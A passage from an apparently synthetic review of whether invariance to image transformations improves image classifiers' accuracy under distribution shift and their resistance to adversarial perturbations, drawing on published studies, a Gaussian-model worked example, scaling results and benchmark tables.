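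The study's results depended heavily on the choice of measure. Deng and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which AugMix uses in training to measure disagreement between lists of class probabilities. A low divergence means high invariance, so we would expect a negative correlation with accuracy. The correlation was −0.861 on the ordinary validation set, but −0.173, +0.131 and −0.297 on three shifted sets.

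This doesn't show that invariance is unrelated to accuracy under shift, because the divergence has the opposite bias and makes unsure models appear invariant. If a model spreads its probability almost evenly over 1,000 classes, its two lists of probabilities look alike even when the top class changes. This happens more often on hard images.

A fairer measure is how often the predicted class stays the same, which is one minus the inconsistency rate. In the study's appendix, this measure also correlated with accuracy on familiar images, but under shift it correlated less strongly than effective invariance did. Average confidence alone did not correlate strongly with accuracy under shift, so confidence can't explain the whole result.

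Still, scores that don't require transforming any images can predict accuracy just as well, so a high correlation with accuracy is not special to invariance. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) ranked a pool of models that included 180 ImageNet classifiers. Over six shifted test sets, average confidence had a mean rank correlation of 0.809 with accuracy. A score that rewards predictions for being both confident and spread over many classes reached 0.935.

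### Better models are better at most things

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, showed that accuracy on shifted data often follows accuracy on familiar data almost exactly. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation in rescaled accuracy. For 949 CIFAR-10 models tested on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but images from another source, a line explained 99.1%. On CIFAR-10, even old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer or on more of the same data moved models along the same line.

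The shifted test sets for effective invariance also included ImageNet-V2 and CINIC-10. On such sets, any score that tracks accuracy on familiar data must also track accuracy on shifted data. If the two accuracies correlate at 0.998 (the square root of 0.996) and effective invariance correlates with familiar accuracy at 0.929, its correlation with shifted accuracy must be between about 0.90 and 0.95. A correlation in that range adds almost no information about shift.

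Accuracy can also produce consistency. When a model classifies both an image and its rotated copy correctly, the two predictions agree. A model with 95% accuracy on upright images and 90% on rotated ones must therefore be consistent for at least 85% of image pairs. With accuracies of 75% and 60%, the minimum is 35%. Anything that improves a model on both kinds of image will tend to make it more consistent, even if it wasn't intended to increase invariance.

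*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* reports that, across 410 image classifiers, the more accurate ones were less sensitive to tiny shifts of the image. For one network, an improved training recipe reduced this sensitivity about as much as an architectural change designed to reduce it. The recipe relied heavily on blending and splicing different training images, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

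A better test would use a dataset where accuracy on familiar data poorly predicts accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues found one in tumour detection, where the shifted images come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. If the more invariant models did better there, general quality could not easily explain it. Confidence could not easily explain it either, because its rank correlation with accuracy on that dataset was only 0.19 in the comparison by Deng, Tu and colleagues.

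### Is the relationship stronger under shift?

The correlation between rotation invariance and accuracy was 0.929 on familiar images and between 0.910 and 0.928 on the three shifted sets. One might expect it to be higher on the shifted sets if invariance mattered more under shift. For colour invariance, the correlation was higher on ImageNet-R than on familiar images and lower on ImageNet-V2. This fits the idea that an invariance is useful when it matches the shift, but the support comes from a single test set.

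Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, tested this more broadly, on 3,222 networks that classify images, rate the sentiment of reviews or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They made ten altered copies of each input and recorded the share that the model assigned to the class it predicted most often for those copies. This score doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the score and accuracy. A value of 0.75 means that in 87.5% of pairs of models, the more invariant one is also more accurate.

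| Task and type of network | Familiar data | Shifted data, models with the same training set | Shifted data, models with different training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, convolutional | 0.792 | 0.750 | 0.650 |
| Sentiment, convolutional | 0.629 | 0.677 | 0.689 |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.829 |
| Sentence pairs, convolutional | 0.704 | 0.570 | 0.534 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 0.771 | 0.750 | 0.730 |

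The relationship was stronger under shift in only one of the five cases. However, it weakened less under shift than a confidence-based estimate of accuracy, which fell from 0.692 to 0.542 on images with the same training set. Invariance may therefore provide some information that confidence does not.

The type of change mattered even more. On shifted images, the correlation was 0.750 for a varied mix of alterations but only 0.202 for flips and crops. Ng and colleagues mislabeled some of the training data for three of the four groups of text models to get a wider range of accuracies. They expected this to make models less stable as well, so part of the correlation in those groups comes from the design of the experiment.

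A correlation is a poor measure of how much invariance helps, because it depends on how closely the models follow a line, not on how steep the line is. Suppose a ten-point drop in the inconsistency rate goes with two points more accuracy on familiar data and eight points more on shifted data. Invariance would appear to help four times as much under shift, yet both correlations could be 0.9.

### Where invariance comes from

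Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, asked whether models owe their invariance to their architecture, to augmentation or to variation in the training images. They compared a ResNet18 with a vision transformer, before and after training on ImageNet and with and without augmentation. For each network, they took the features just before the final classification step and calculated

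invariance = (b − d) / b

where d is the distance between the features of an image and those of its transformed copy, and b is the distance between one random image and a transformed copy of another. A value of 1 means that the features don't move, and 0 means that the copy is as far away as an unrelated image.

The networks got most of their invariance from the training images. Even without augmentation, training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in appearance such as brightness. The transformer ended up slightly more invariant to shifts than the convolutional network. To find out what varies in ImageNet, Bouchacourt and colleagues looked for the transformations that bring two images of the same class closest together. These differed from class to class, and 78% of them changed appearance rather than geometry. The networks mostly became invariant to the kinds of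 change in the data.

Standard augmentation with crops and flips made the networks only slightly more invariant to shifts, and hardly more invariant to scale. But random crops raised the ResNet18's accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%, so a large part of their benefit may come from something other than invariance. Random crops also lowered accuracy for about 12% of the classes, by up to 22 points.

Training also reduced invariance to rotation and shear, even as the networks went from guessing to recognizing most images. A network can therefore become much more accurate on ordinary photographs while losing rotation invariance. This is compatible with the finding that accuracy and effective invariance to rotation rose together among the 150 finished models, because that finding compares different models after training, whereas this one tracks changes within networks during training.

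### Measurements on recent vision models

A recent model can be very stable under one change and fragile under another. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network that learns without labels, by using its features to mark out the objects in an image. The overlap with the correct regions was 0.762 for unmodified images, 0.760 after a shift and 0.456 after a quarter turn. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that the features of DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, were the most stable of those tested when the viewpoint changed. It suggests that training on augmented views and on more data may both have contributed.

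*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model chose the correct object name from seven options at least 94.5% of the time on images rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. However, each question also included an upright image of the object, so a model could answer without recognizing the rotated one.

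The models did much worse when asked whether one image was a rotated copy of the other. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, GPT-5.2 was right 75.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.9%, while four Qwen models scored 51% to 57%, close to guessing. On photographs, GPT-5.2 reached 99.5%. Invariant classification isn't enough for this task, because a classifier can label two images "dog" without determining whether they are the same picture. But the gap between photographs and unfamiliar characters suggests that the models rely partly on recognizing the object, which helps less when the shape is new to them.

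### Changing only the invariance

Statistical controls can remove some of the confounding. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) describes a contest to find measures that predict how well networks generalize. The organizers grouped networks that shared settings, such as learning rate and depth, and checked whether a measure was still informative within each group. *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization metric* (2021) describes an invariance score entered in the contest, based on stability under augmentation, and reports good results. But holding two settings fixed leaves all the others free to affect both the measure and generalization, as *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) points out, and holding every setting fixed leaves no differences to study.

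An experiment would need networks with the same architecture, initial weights, training images and number of updates. All of them would train on the same transformed copies, since otherwise some would learn from more varied images. Only the strength of a consistency penalty would differ, and researchers have already varied it this way to study clean accuracy. Because this penalty can also help by discouraging overconfidence, a control group would need a penalty that lowers confidence without rewarding consistency.

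The researchers would then measure each network's inconsistency rate and test the network on familiar images, shifts the penalty covers and shifts it doesn't cover. If invariance is the cause and matters more under shift, the penalty should remove the largest share of errors on the shifts it covers, and the control penalty should not.

The AugMix experiments come fairly close to this design. Adding the consistency loss while keeping the same image blending removed about a seventh of the errors on corrupted images. This is better evidence of a causal effect than any of the correlations, but the experiments had no control penalty.

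Other interventions change more than invariance. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains networks to rely on the same evidence in an image after a geometric change. Its method reached 40.87% accuracy on ObjectNet, a shifted test set, 1.75 points above the best competing method. Because the training also affects which evidence the network uses, the gain may not come from invariance alone. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) redesigns a vision transformer so that its predictions stay the same under about 99% of shifts that wrap around the image edge, including shifts by a fraction of a pixel. The model's accuracy on ordinary images is competitive with that of similar models, so near-perfect invariance to shifts doesn't seem to bring a large gain there.

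Canonicalization does not change the network's weights, so any improvement on rotated images must come from changing the input. Earlier methods of this type often lowered accuracy on images that were already upright, because they sometimes rotated them unnecessarily. The method in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) therefore rotates only unusual inputs and passes familiar-looking images directly to the classifier.

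## Why does resisting adversarial perturbations take more data, and can invariance reduce the need?

Zhu and colleagues argued that invariance is more useful under attack because resisting attacks takes more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that it does for a simple task in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In that task, one labelled example is enough to classify unmodified inputs, but resisting an attack takes many, and the number grows with the size of the input.

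### The Gaussian model

In their Gaussian model, an input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of d pixels, with a label y of +1 or −1. Inputs labelled +1 scatter around a fixed pattern θ, and inputs labelled −1 scatter around the opposite pattern, −θ. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and each number in x contains independent random noise with standard deviation σ. The learner has to estimate θ from n labelled examples.

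The simplest estimate, w, is the average of y·x over the examples. Multiplying by y flips the sign of the examples in the second class, so all the examples scatter around θ. To classify a new input, the learner multiplies each number in the input by the matching weight in w, adds up the products, and predicts +1 if the sum is positive.

One example gives very noisy weights, but the score sums over all d coordinates. For an input of the first class, the pattern contributes about +1 at every coordinate, or d in total. The noise terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving about σ²√d. The classifier therefore works if σ² is well below √d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that its clean error is at most 1% if σ is below a constant times d^(1/4).

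An attacker who can change every number by up to ε can get around this cancellation. The best attack moves each number by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Noise makes the weights larger in absolute value, so it strengthens the attack without making the score more informative. Averaging more examples shrinks the noise, and for ε up to ¼, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough to bring the robust error down to 1%. If ε is below ¼ · d^(−1/4), one example is still enough.

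No algorithm can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues assumed that the entries of θ come from a normal distribution, and proved that if n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error is almost 50%, about what a learner would get by giving every input the same label.

The attack in their proof uses z, the best estimate of θ that anyone could make from the n examples. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs scatter around z in one class and around −z in the other. If no entry of z is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract z from every input of the first class and add it to every input of the second. Both classes then scatter around zero, and nothing in the input reveals the label. When n is small, a typical entry of z is about √n/σ, and the largest of the d entries is about √(2 ln d) times that. The attack therefore works until n reaches roughly ε²σ²/(2 ln d), where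 σ² is proportional to √d in this model.

This attack uses the same shift for every input of a class and doesn't depend on the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the bound therefore also holds when the average of each class moves by up to ε per coordinate between training and use and nobody tampers with individual inputs. In this model, distribution shift and attack increase the amount of data needed for the same reason.

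### A worked example

The theorems don't specify their constants, so they don't give the number of examples a particular task needs. Readers can use the formulas below to check the following example, which is not from the paper. Let d be 10,000, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ = 5 and ε = ¼.

An attacked input gets the right label exactly when y(w·x) > ε‖w‖₁. Here w·x is the score, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, then

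clean error = Φ( −w·θ / (σ‖w‖₂) )

robust error = Φ( −(w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

After averaging n examples, each weight is the true entry of θ plus noise with standard deviation s = σ/√n. With 10,000 coordinates, the sums are close to their typical values:

w·θ ≈ d

‖w‖₂ ≈ √( d(1 + s²) )

‖w‖₁ ≈ d · m, where m = s√(2/π) · e^(−1/(2s²)) + 1 − 2Φ(−1/s)

The number m is the average absolute value of a weight. It would be 1 if the learner knew θ exactly.

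| Training data | s | m | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example | 5 | 4.07 | 0.004% | 53% |
| Two examples | 3.54 | 2.93 | 0.000003% | 7% |
| Four examples | 2.5 | 2.15 | below 10⁻¹¹% | 0.03% |
| One example, averaged over sets of four coordinates | 2.5 | 2.15 | below 10⁻¹¹% | 0.03% |

With one example, the average score for the first class is 10,000, and the attack lowers it by ¼ × 40,700, or about 10,200. That is slightly more than the average score, so the attack succeeds on just over half of the inputs. With four examples, the attack lowers the score by only about 5,400.

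The last row of the table shows what invariance can do. Suppose the inputs are pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, and the learner knows that θ looks the same after a quarter turn. Quarter turns divide the pixels into 2,500 sets of four, and θ has the same value at all four pixels of a set. The learner can therefore rotate the one training example into all four positions and average the copies. The pattern stays as it was, while the noise at each pixel is now the average of four independent values, so its standard deviation falls from 5 to 2.5. That is what four separate examples would achieve, and it reduces the robust error from 53% to 0.03%. (The error varies a little more from one training example to another, because only 2,500 noise values are independent.)

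Invariance multiplies the data by four in both tasks, but only the robust task was short of data. On unmodified inputs, one example already gave an error of 0.004%, so invariance could reduce it by at most 0.004 percentage points. Measured in percentage points, the benefit is therefore larger in the robust task, which supports Zhu and colleagues. Measured by the share of errors removed, the benefit is about the same, since invariance removes more than 99.9% of the errors in each task.

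The symmetric classifier is more robust only because its weights are closer to θ. Its symmetry doesn't block the attack, because the attacker's best perturbation follows the signs of the weights. That perturbation is therefore also unchanged by quarter turns, and the classifier responds to it fully.

Imposing a false symmetry would do great damage. If the signs of θ within each set of four were random, averaging would leave only a quarter of the pattern's contribution to the score. By the same formulas, the clean error would be about 2.5% and the robust error about 98%.

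The 53% also applies only to plain averaging. A method that uses the fact that the entries are +1 or −1 can zero out the weights that are too uncertain to be worth the risk and shrink the others. With one example, this lowers the robust error to about 15%, which is still thousands of times the clean error of plain averaging.

Larger symmetries further reduce the number of examples needed for robustness. If θ is constant over sets of k coordinates, that number falls from the order of ε²√d to ε²√d/k, so sets of about √d coordinates would cancel the growth with dimension. In ordinary learning, a network's structure can reduce the number of examples even more. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, describe a task in which a convolutional network needs a constant number of examples and a fully connected one needs a number proportional to d. In their simplified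 version, every input has a single non-zero coordinate, whose sign is the label. A fully connected network trained by gradient descent can compare inputs only through their inner products, which are zero unless the same coordinate occurred in training, so it does no better than chance on unfamiliar coordinates. Neither calculation shows that symmetric networks withstand real attacks, and separate experiments are needed to test that.

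### Removing the perturbation by rounding

Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which some classifiers need no extra data to resist attack. Each number in the input is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern with a probability slightly above one half. As before, one example is enough for a low error on clean inputs, but classifiers that only add up weighted inputs need many more to resist attack.

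But suppose the classifier first rounds each number to +1 or −1, according to its sign. If ε is below 1, the attacker can't change any sign, so rounding restores the original input. The inconsistency rate under attack is zero, so the robust error equals the clean error, and one example is enough for both. Rounding makes the classifier invariant to the attack itself, whereas the quarter-turn symmetry only improved the estimate of θ.

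MNIST images consist mostly of nearly black and nearly white pixels, so rounding each pixel to black or white should help. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. Even without adversarial training, it was nearly as robust as the best networks of the time against perturbations of up to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference. Its photographs contain many intermediate shades, and rounding them would remove information a classifier needs.

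The lower bound for the Gaussian model applies to algorithms that have to work for nearly every possible θ, and Schmidt and colleagues note that prior knowledge about the right θ could get around it. They give convolution and pooling as examples of prior knowledge already built into networks, and suggest that adding more could make classifiers more robust. A known symmetry is also prior knowledge, so it could reduce the data needed in the same way.

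### Overfitting in adversarial training

Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how data affect adversarial robustness. They concluded that a model needs more examples to be both accurate and robust than just to be accurate, and that the number needed grows with the dimension of the input. They also warned that most of the proofs concern artificial distributions like the two above, which are much simpler than real data.

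Schmidt and colleagues also provided the first evidence from photographs. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly all the training images correctly, even under attack. Much of this robustness did not carry over to test images, where accuracy was 87% without attack but only 47% under attack, then the best published robust accuracy. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90%, and the gap between training and test performance was small.

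They also varied the amount of data using SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Clean accuracy reached its maximum with significantly fewer images than robust accuracy did. One would expect this if robustness is the part of the task that lacks data.

Longer training can make the problem worse. Partway through adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images begins to fall while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, which is called robust overfitting. Early attempts to fix this with data augmentation did not help much. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that augmentation works when combined with averaging the network's parameters over the course of training. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 60.1% robust accuracy without additional images, about three points above the previous best.

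This is weaker evidence for invariance than it sounds. The most successful augmentations pasted part of one photograph into another, which does not produce a new version of a single input with the same correct answer. They may have helped by making the training set harder to memorise. The three-point gain is also small next to the gains other researchers have achieved with more images.

### Unlabelled and generated images

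In the worked example, a classifier that has learned from one labelled example is right on 99.996% of unmodified inputs, so it can label three more by itself. The learner can then average all four almost as if a person had labelled them. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that with this approach, robust classification in the Gaussian model needs only as many labels as ordinary classification, provided the learner has enough unlabelled inputs.

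They applied the idea to CIFAR-10 by having an ordinary classifier label 500,000 additional photographs, then training adversarially on these and the original training set. The resulting network had 59.5% robust accuracy and 89.7% clean accuracy. At least some of the extra data that robust learning needs can therefore be unlabelled, which makes it cheaper to obtain than labelled hospital scans.

Later work replaced collected photographs with generated images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached 70.7% with images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. By then, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had used as many as 50 million generated images, a thousand times the size of the original training set.

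These generators learned from the CIFAR-10 training images, so any information about cats or ships in their output came from those images or from the generator's design. The 50,000 originals must have held more usable information than earlier adversarial training extracted. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. The later results fit that suggestion only if we read it as a claim about the training method rather than a limit on every algorithm. A generator can be seen as learned augmentation that varies pose, colour and background together without anyone listing the transformations. On that reading, the results are some evidence that knowledge of how inputs can vary substitutes for data. But generated images also add new objects, so they don't isolate the effect of invariance.

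### How robust accuracy scales

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on the size of the network and the number and quality of its training images. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. They then fitted the test loss, which combines clean and attacked performance, with the formula

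L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. B and E both depend on image quality, so poor images make extra data less useful and also raise the lowest loss that training can reach.

By the formula, the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Using the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. A larger run, with 300 million different generated images, reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy. A network trained only on generated images still reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

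More data therefore helps, but the returns diminish fast. They estimate that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. This is a strong practical reason to look for a substitute for data. Invariance could help by making each image as useful as several, but that would shrink only B / D^β, not the network-size term or E.

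On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) increased the number of training images from about one million to more than a billion (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*). They kept the computation manageable by training first on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger ones. The table shows some of their results, with robust accuracy measured under a 20-step PGD attack. Both networks are vision transformers, and the second has about twice as many parameters as the first.

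| Network | Training images available | Images processed, with repeats | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 0.29 billion | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-L | about 13 million | 0.29 billion | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | about 13 million | 0.83 billion | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L | about 400 million | 2.6 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 million | 0.29 billion | 76.7% | 54.8% |
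| ViT-H | about 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With the original 1.3 million images, the larger network raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve robust accuracy. With about 13 million images and longer training, it improved both. This fits the idea that a shortage of data limits robust accuracy before it limits clean accuracy.

The comparison between the two ViT-H networks is less clear. The larger dataset and longer training added 13.4 points of robust accuracy and 6.6 points of clean accuracy. But there were about twice as many errors to remove under attack, so the share removed was almost the same, 30% against 28%. Both networks trained against attacks, so their clean accuracy isn't what ordinary training would give, and the comparison may understate how much more data robustness needs. Most of the gain came from longer training combined with new images, since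 the first two rows, which differ only in the variety of images, are about one point apart.

### Current records and the limits of the benchmark

RobustBench, the usual leaderboard, measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 network has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 73.7% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, the leaderboard's best result is 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255. On both datasets, the robust networks lose some clean accuracy compared with ordinary ones.

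The highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet appears to be 71.0%, from a model outside that list. Wang and colleagues reached it in January 2024 with the largest network they trained on a billion images, which had 83.9% clean accuracy. The newest model that Bunzel found on RobustBench also dates from 2024, so progress on these benchmarks seems to have been slow since then, while other AI benchmarks from the same period have largely been solved.

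A network with high robust accuracy may still divide images into classes differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers, the best of which had 62.3% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images. The researchers generated pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed with high confidence, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the pictures where it was one of the two, each classifier matched a person's choice only 49% to 51% of the time, which is chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The pictures were chosen to expose errors, so these figures don't describe ordinary photographs. But they show that training for stability within ε of natural images can leave the boundaries between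 classes badly placed elsewhere.

Part of the remaining error on CIFAR-10 comes from the benchmark itself. The scaling formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. They judged 727 invalid, meaning they no longer showed a recognizable object of the labelled class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example by confidently seeing the wrong animal.

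Such perturbations do not preserve the label. If people got all the remaining test images right, their average accuracy under this attack would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The exact figure is uncertain because it relies on three raters from one research team, and the attacks they viewed were aimed at the network, not at them. When Bartoldson and colleagues left out the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose to 79.5% and the estimate for people rose to 96.5%. Invalid images therefore explain only part of the shortfall, and better data or better use of invariance might reduce the remaining gap of about 17 points.

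## Do models built or trained for invariance withstand attacks better?

Whether invariance helps depends on the attack. If the attacker can only rotate or shift an image, a model that is exactly invariant to those changes loses no accuracy, and approximately invariant models lose much less than ordinary ones. Studies have found conflicting results on whether invariance to rotations or shifts helps against attacks that change individual pixels.

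### Attacks that rotate and shift

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate each image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. These changes have only three parameters (an angle and two distances), so the attacker can try 775 combinations on every image and keep the worst. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained in different ways. "Worst of ten" means that the trainer applies ten random transformations to each training image and trains on the result with the highest loss.

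| Dataset and training | Unmodified images | One random transformation | Worst transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

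The ordinary CIFAR-10 network is 89.8 points less accurate under the worst transformation than on unmodified images, so its inconsistency rate is at least 89.8%. Random augmentation makes the CIFAR-10 network accurate under the average transformation, but an attacker with 775 attempts still finds an error on about 40% of images. On ImageNet, random augmentation lowered accuracy on unmodified images by ten points and gave almost no protection, while worst-of-ten training raised accuracy under attack by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unmodified images.

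Gradient attacks are bad at finding the rotations and shifts that fool a model, so a test of spatial robustness that relies on them can make a fragile model look safe. When Engstrom and colleagues followed the gradient of the loss with respect to the rotation angle and the two shift distances, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 62.7% accuracy. Trying ten random choices of these values reduced it to 20.1%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle changes, and a gradient attack gets stuck on them. Mądry and colleagues showed with 100,000 random starts that pixel attacks don't have this problem.

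Yang and colleagues added a consistency penalty to worst-of-ten training. Accuracy under the worst transformation rose from 71.2% to 77.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.4% to 92.7% on the house numbers of SVHN, cutting errors by more than a fifth on both datasets. Clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training on SVHN (96.1% versus 95.5%) but lower on CIFAR-10 (90.4% versus 92.1%). Yang and colleagues also proved that spatial robustness need not reduce clean accuracy if all versions of an image have the same label, and they expect a gain when the natural data already contain these versions. This fits the SVHN result, since house numbers appear at many tilts in photographs.

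In the same study, a network equivariant to quarter turns, reflections and shifts had only 16.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the worst transformation when trained with standard augmentation. This is probably because the attack rotates images by up to 30 degrees, while the network's symmetry covers turns of 90 degrees. Adding random rotations in training raised its accuracy to 71.6%. An ordinary network trained with random transformations and the consistency penalty reached 73.5%, so the special architecture had no advantage against this attack.

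Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Training or Architecture?*, reached the opposite conclusion using a design that matches the attack. The design rotates every image until its average brightness gradient, the direction in which the picture gets lighter overall, points upwards. They tested CIFAR-10 networks on rotations through the full circle in one-degree steps.

| Method | Unmodified images | Average over rotations | Worst rotation |
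|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0% | 40.1% | 1.3% |
| Random rotations in training | 85.5% | 76.0% | 44.7% |
| Adversarial rotations with a consistency penalty | 71.3% | 70.3% | 52.3% |
| Standard pose | 88.0% | 84.1% | 68.6% |
| Standard pose and random rotations in training | 85.4% | 81.8% | 71.1% |

Because digital rotations are inexact, worst-case accuracy remains 14 points below clean accuracy, even with random rotations in training. The method still beats every form of training in the comparison by a wide margin. Rotations through a full circle are also probably harder to learn from examples than rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, because they cover a much larger range.

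The advantage was smaller on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion photographs. Lesions have no upright position, so ordinary training already covers many orientations. The ordinary network had 82.5% accuracy under the worst rotation, and the standard pose with random rotations raised it to 88.6%.

None of this protects against pixel changes. The standard pose might even help an attacker who changes pixels, because if the image's average gradient is close to zero, a tiny change can make the pose jump.

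### The argument that equivariance also resists pixel attacks

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, argue that equivariance makes a network harder to fool by changing an image's pixels. Their argument starts from the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class. If the margin at an image is m and its gradient nearby is never longer than L, then no perturbation shorter than m/L can make the other class win.

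In a network equivariant to rotations, the gradient of the margin provably has the same length at every rotated version of an image, so an image and its rotated copies have the same robustness guarantee. This holds for exact rotations, but the gradients can be equal and still large. If a perturbation of length 0.01 fools the network on an upright image of a cat, a perturbation of the same length fools it on that image turned by 90 degrees.

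The symmetry is also of little use for images that lie between the rotated versions. Wang and colleagues' networks use quarter turns, so the orbit of an image contains at most four distinct pictures. A small pixel change can't turn a typical photograph into another of these, so it takes the photograph out of the orbit. They acknowledge in their proof that equivariance does not constrain how the gradient varies in such directions.

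Their experimental results are much stronger than this theory suggests. A ten-layer network with only equivariant convolutions reached 64.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at ε = 0.01, without adversarial training. The appendix compares it with an ordinary convolutional network that had adversarial training.

| ε | Equivariant network, PGD accuracy | Adversarially trained ordinary network, PGD accuracy |
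|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| 0.02 | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| 0.03 | 52.4% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | 37.8% | 42.1% |

The adversarially trained network is ahead at all four attack sizes, but only by two to four points. Coming that close would be remarkable for a network that has never trained on an attacked image. *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy under attack at 8/255 (about 0.03) of 0.05% for a network with ordinary training and 0.00% after training on random rotations.

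This result is so unusual that it should be tested with stronger attacks than the two Wang and colleagues used. They used PGD and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step in the direction of PGD's first step. Both attacks follow the gradient, so when it is flat or misleading, they fail to find harmful perturbations that exist nearby, a problem known as gradient masking.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a network on MNIST against three kinds of pixel attack. It appeared to resist all three when the attacks used gradients, but attacks that need no gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50%. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which left the gradient at zero for most pixels. Equivariant layers may give real protection, but Wang and colleagues report no gradient-free attack,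 which would be the obvious test.

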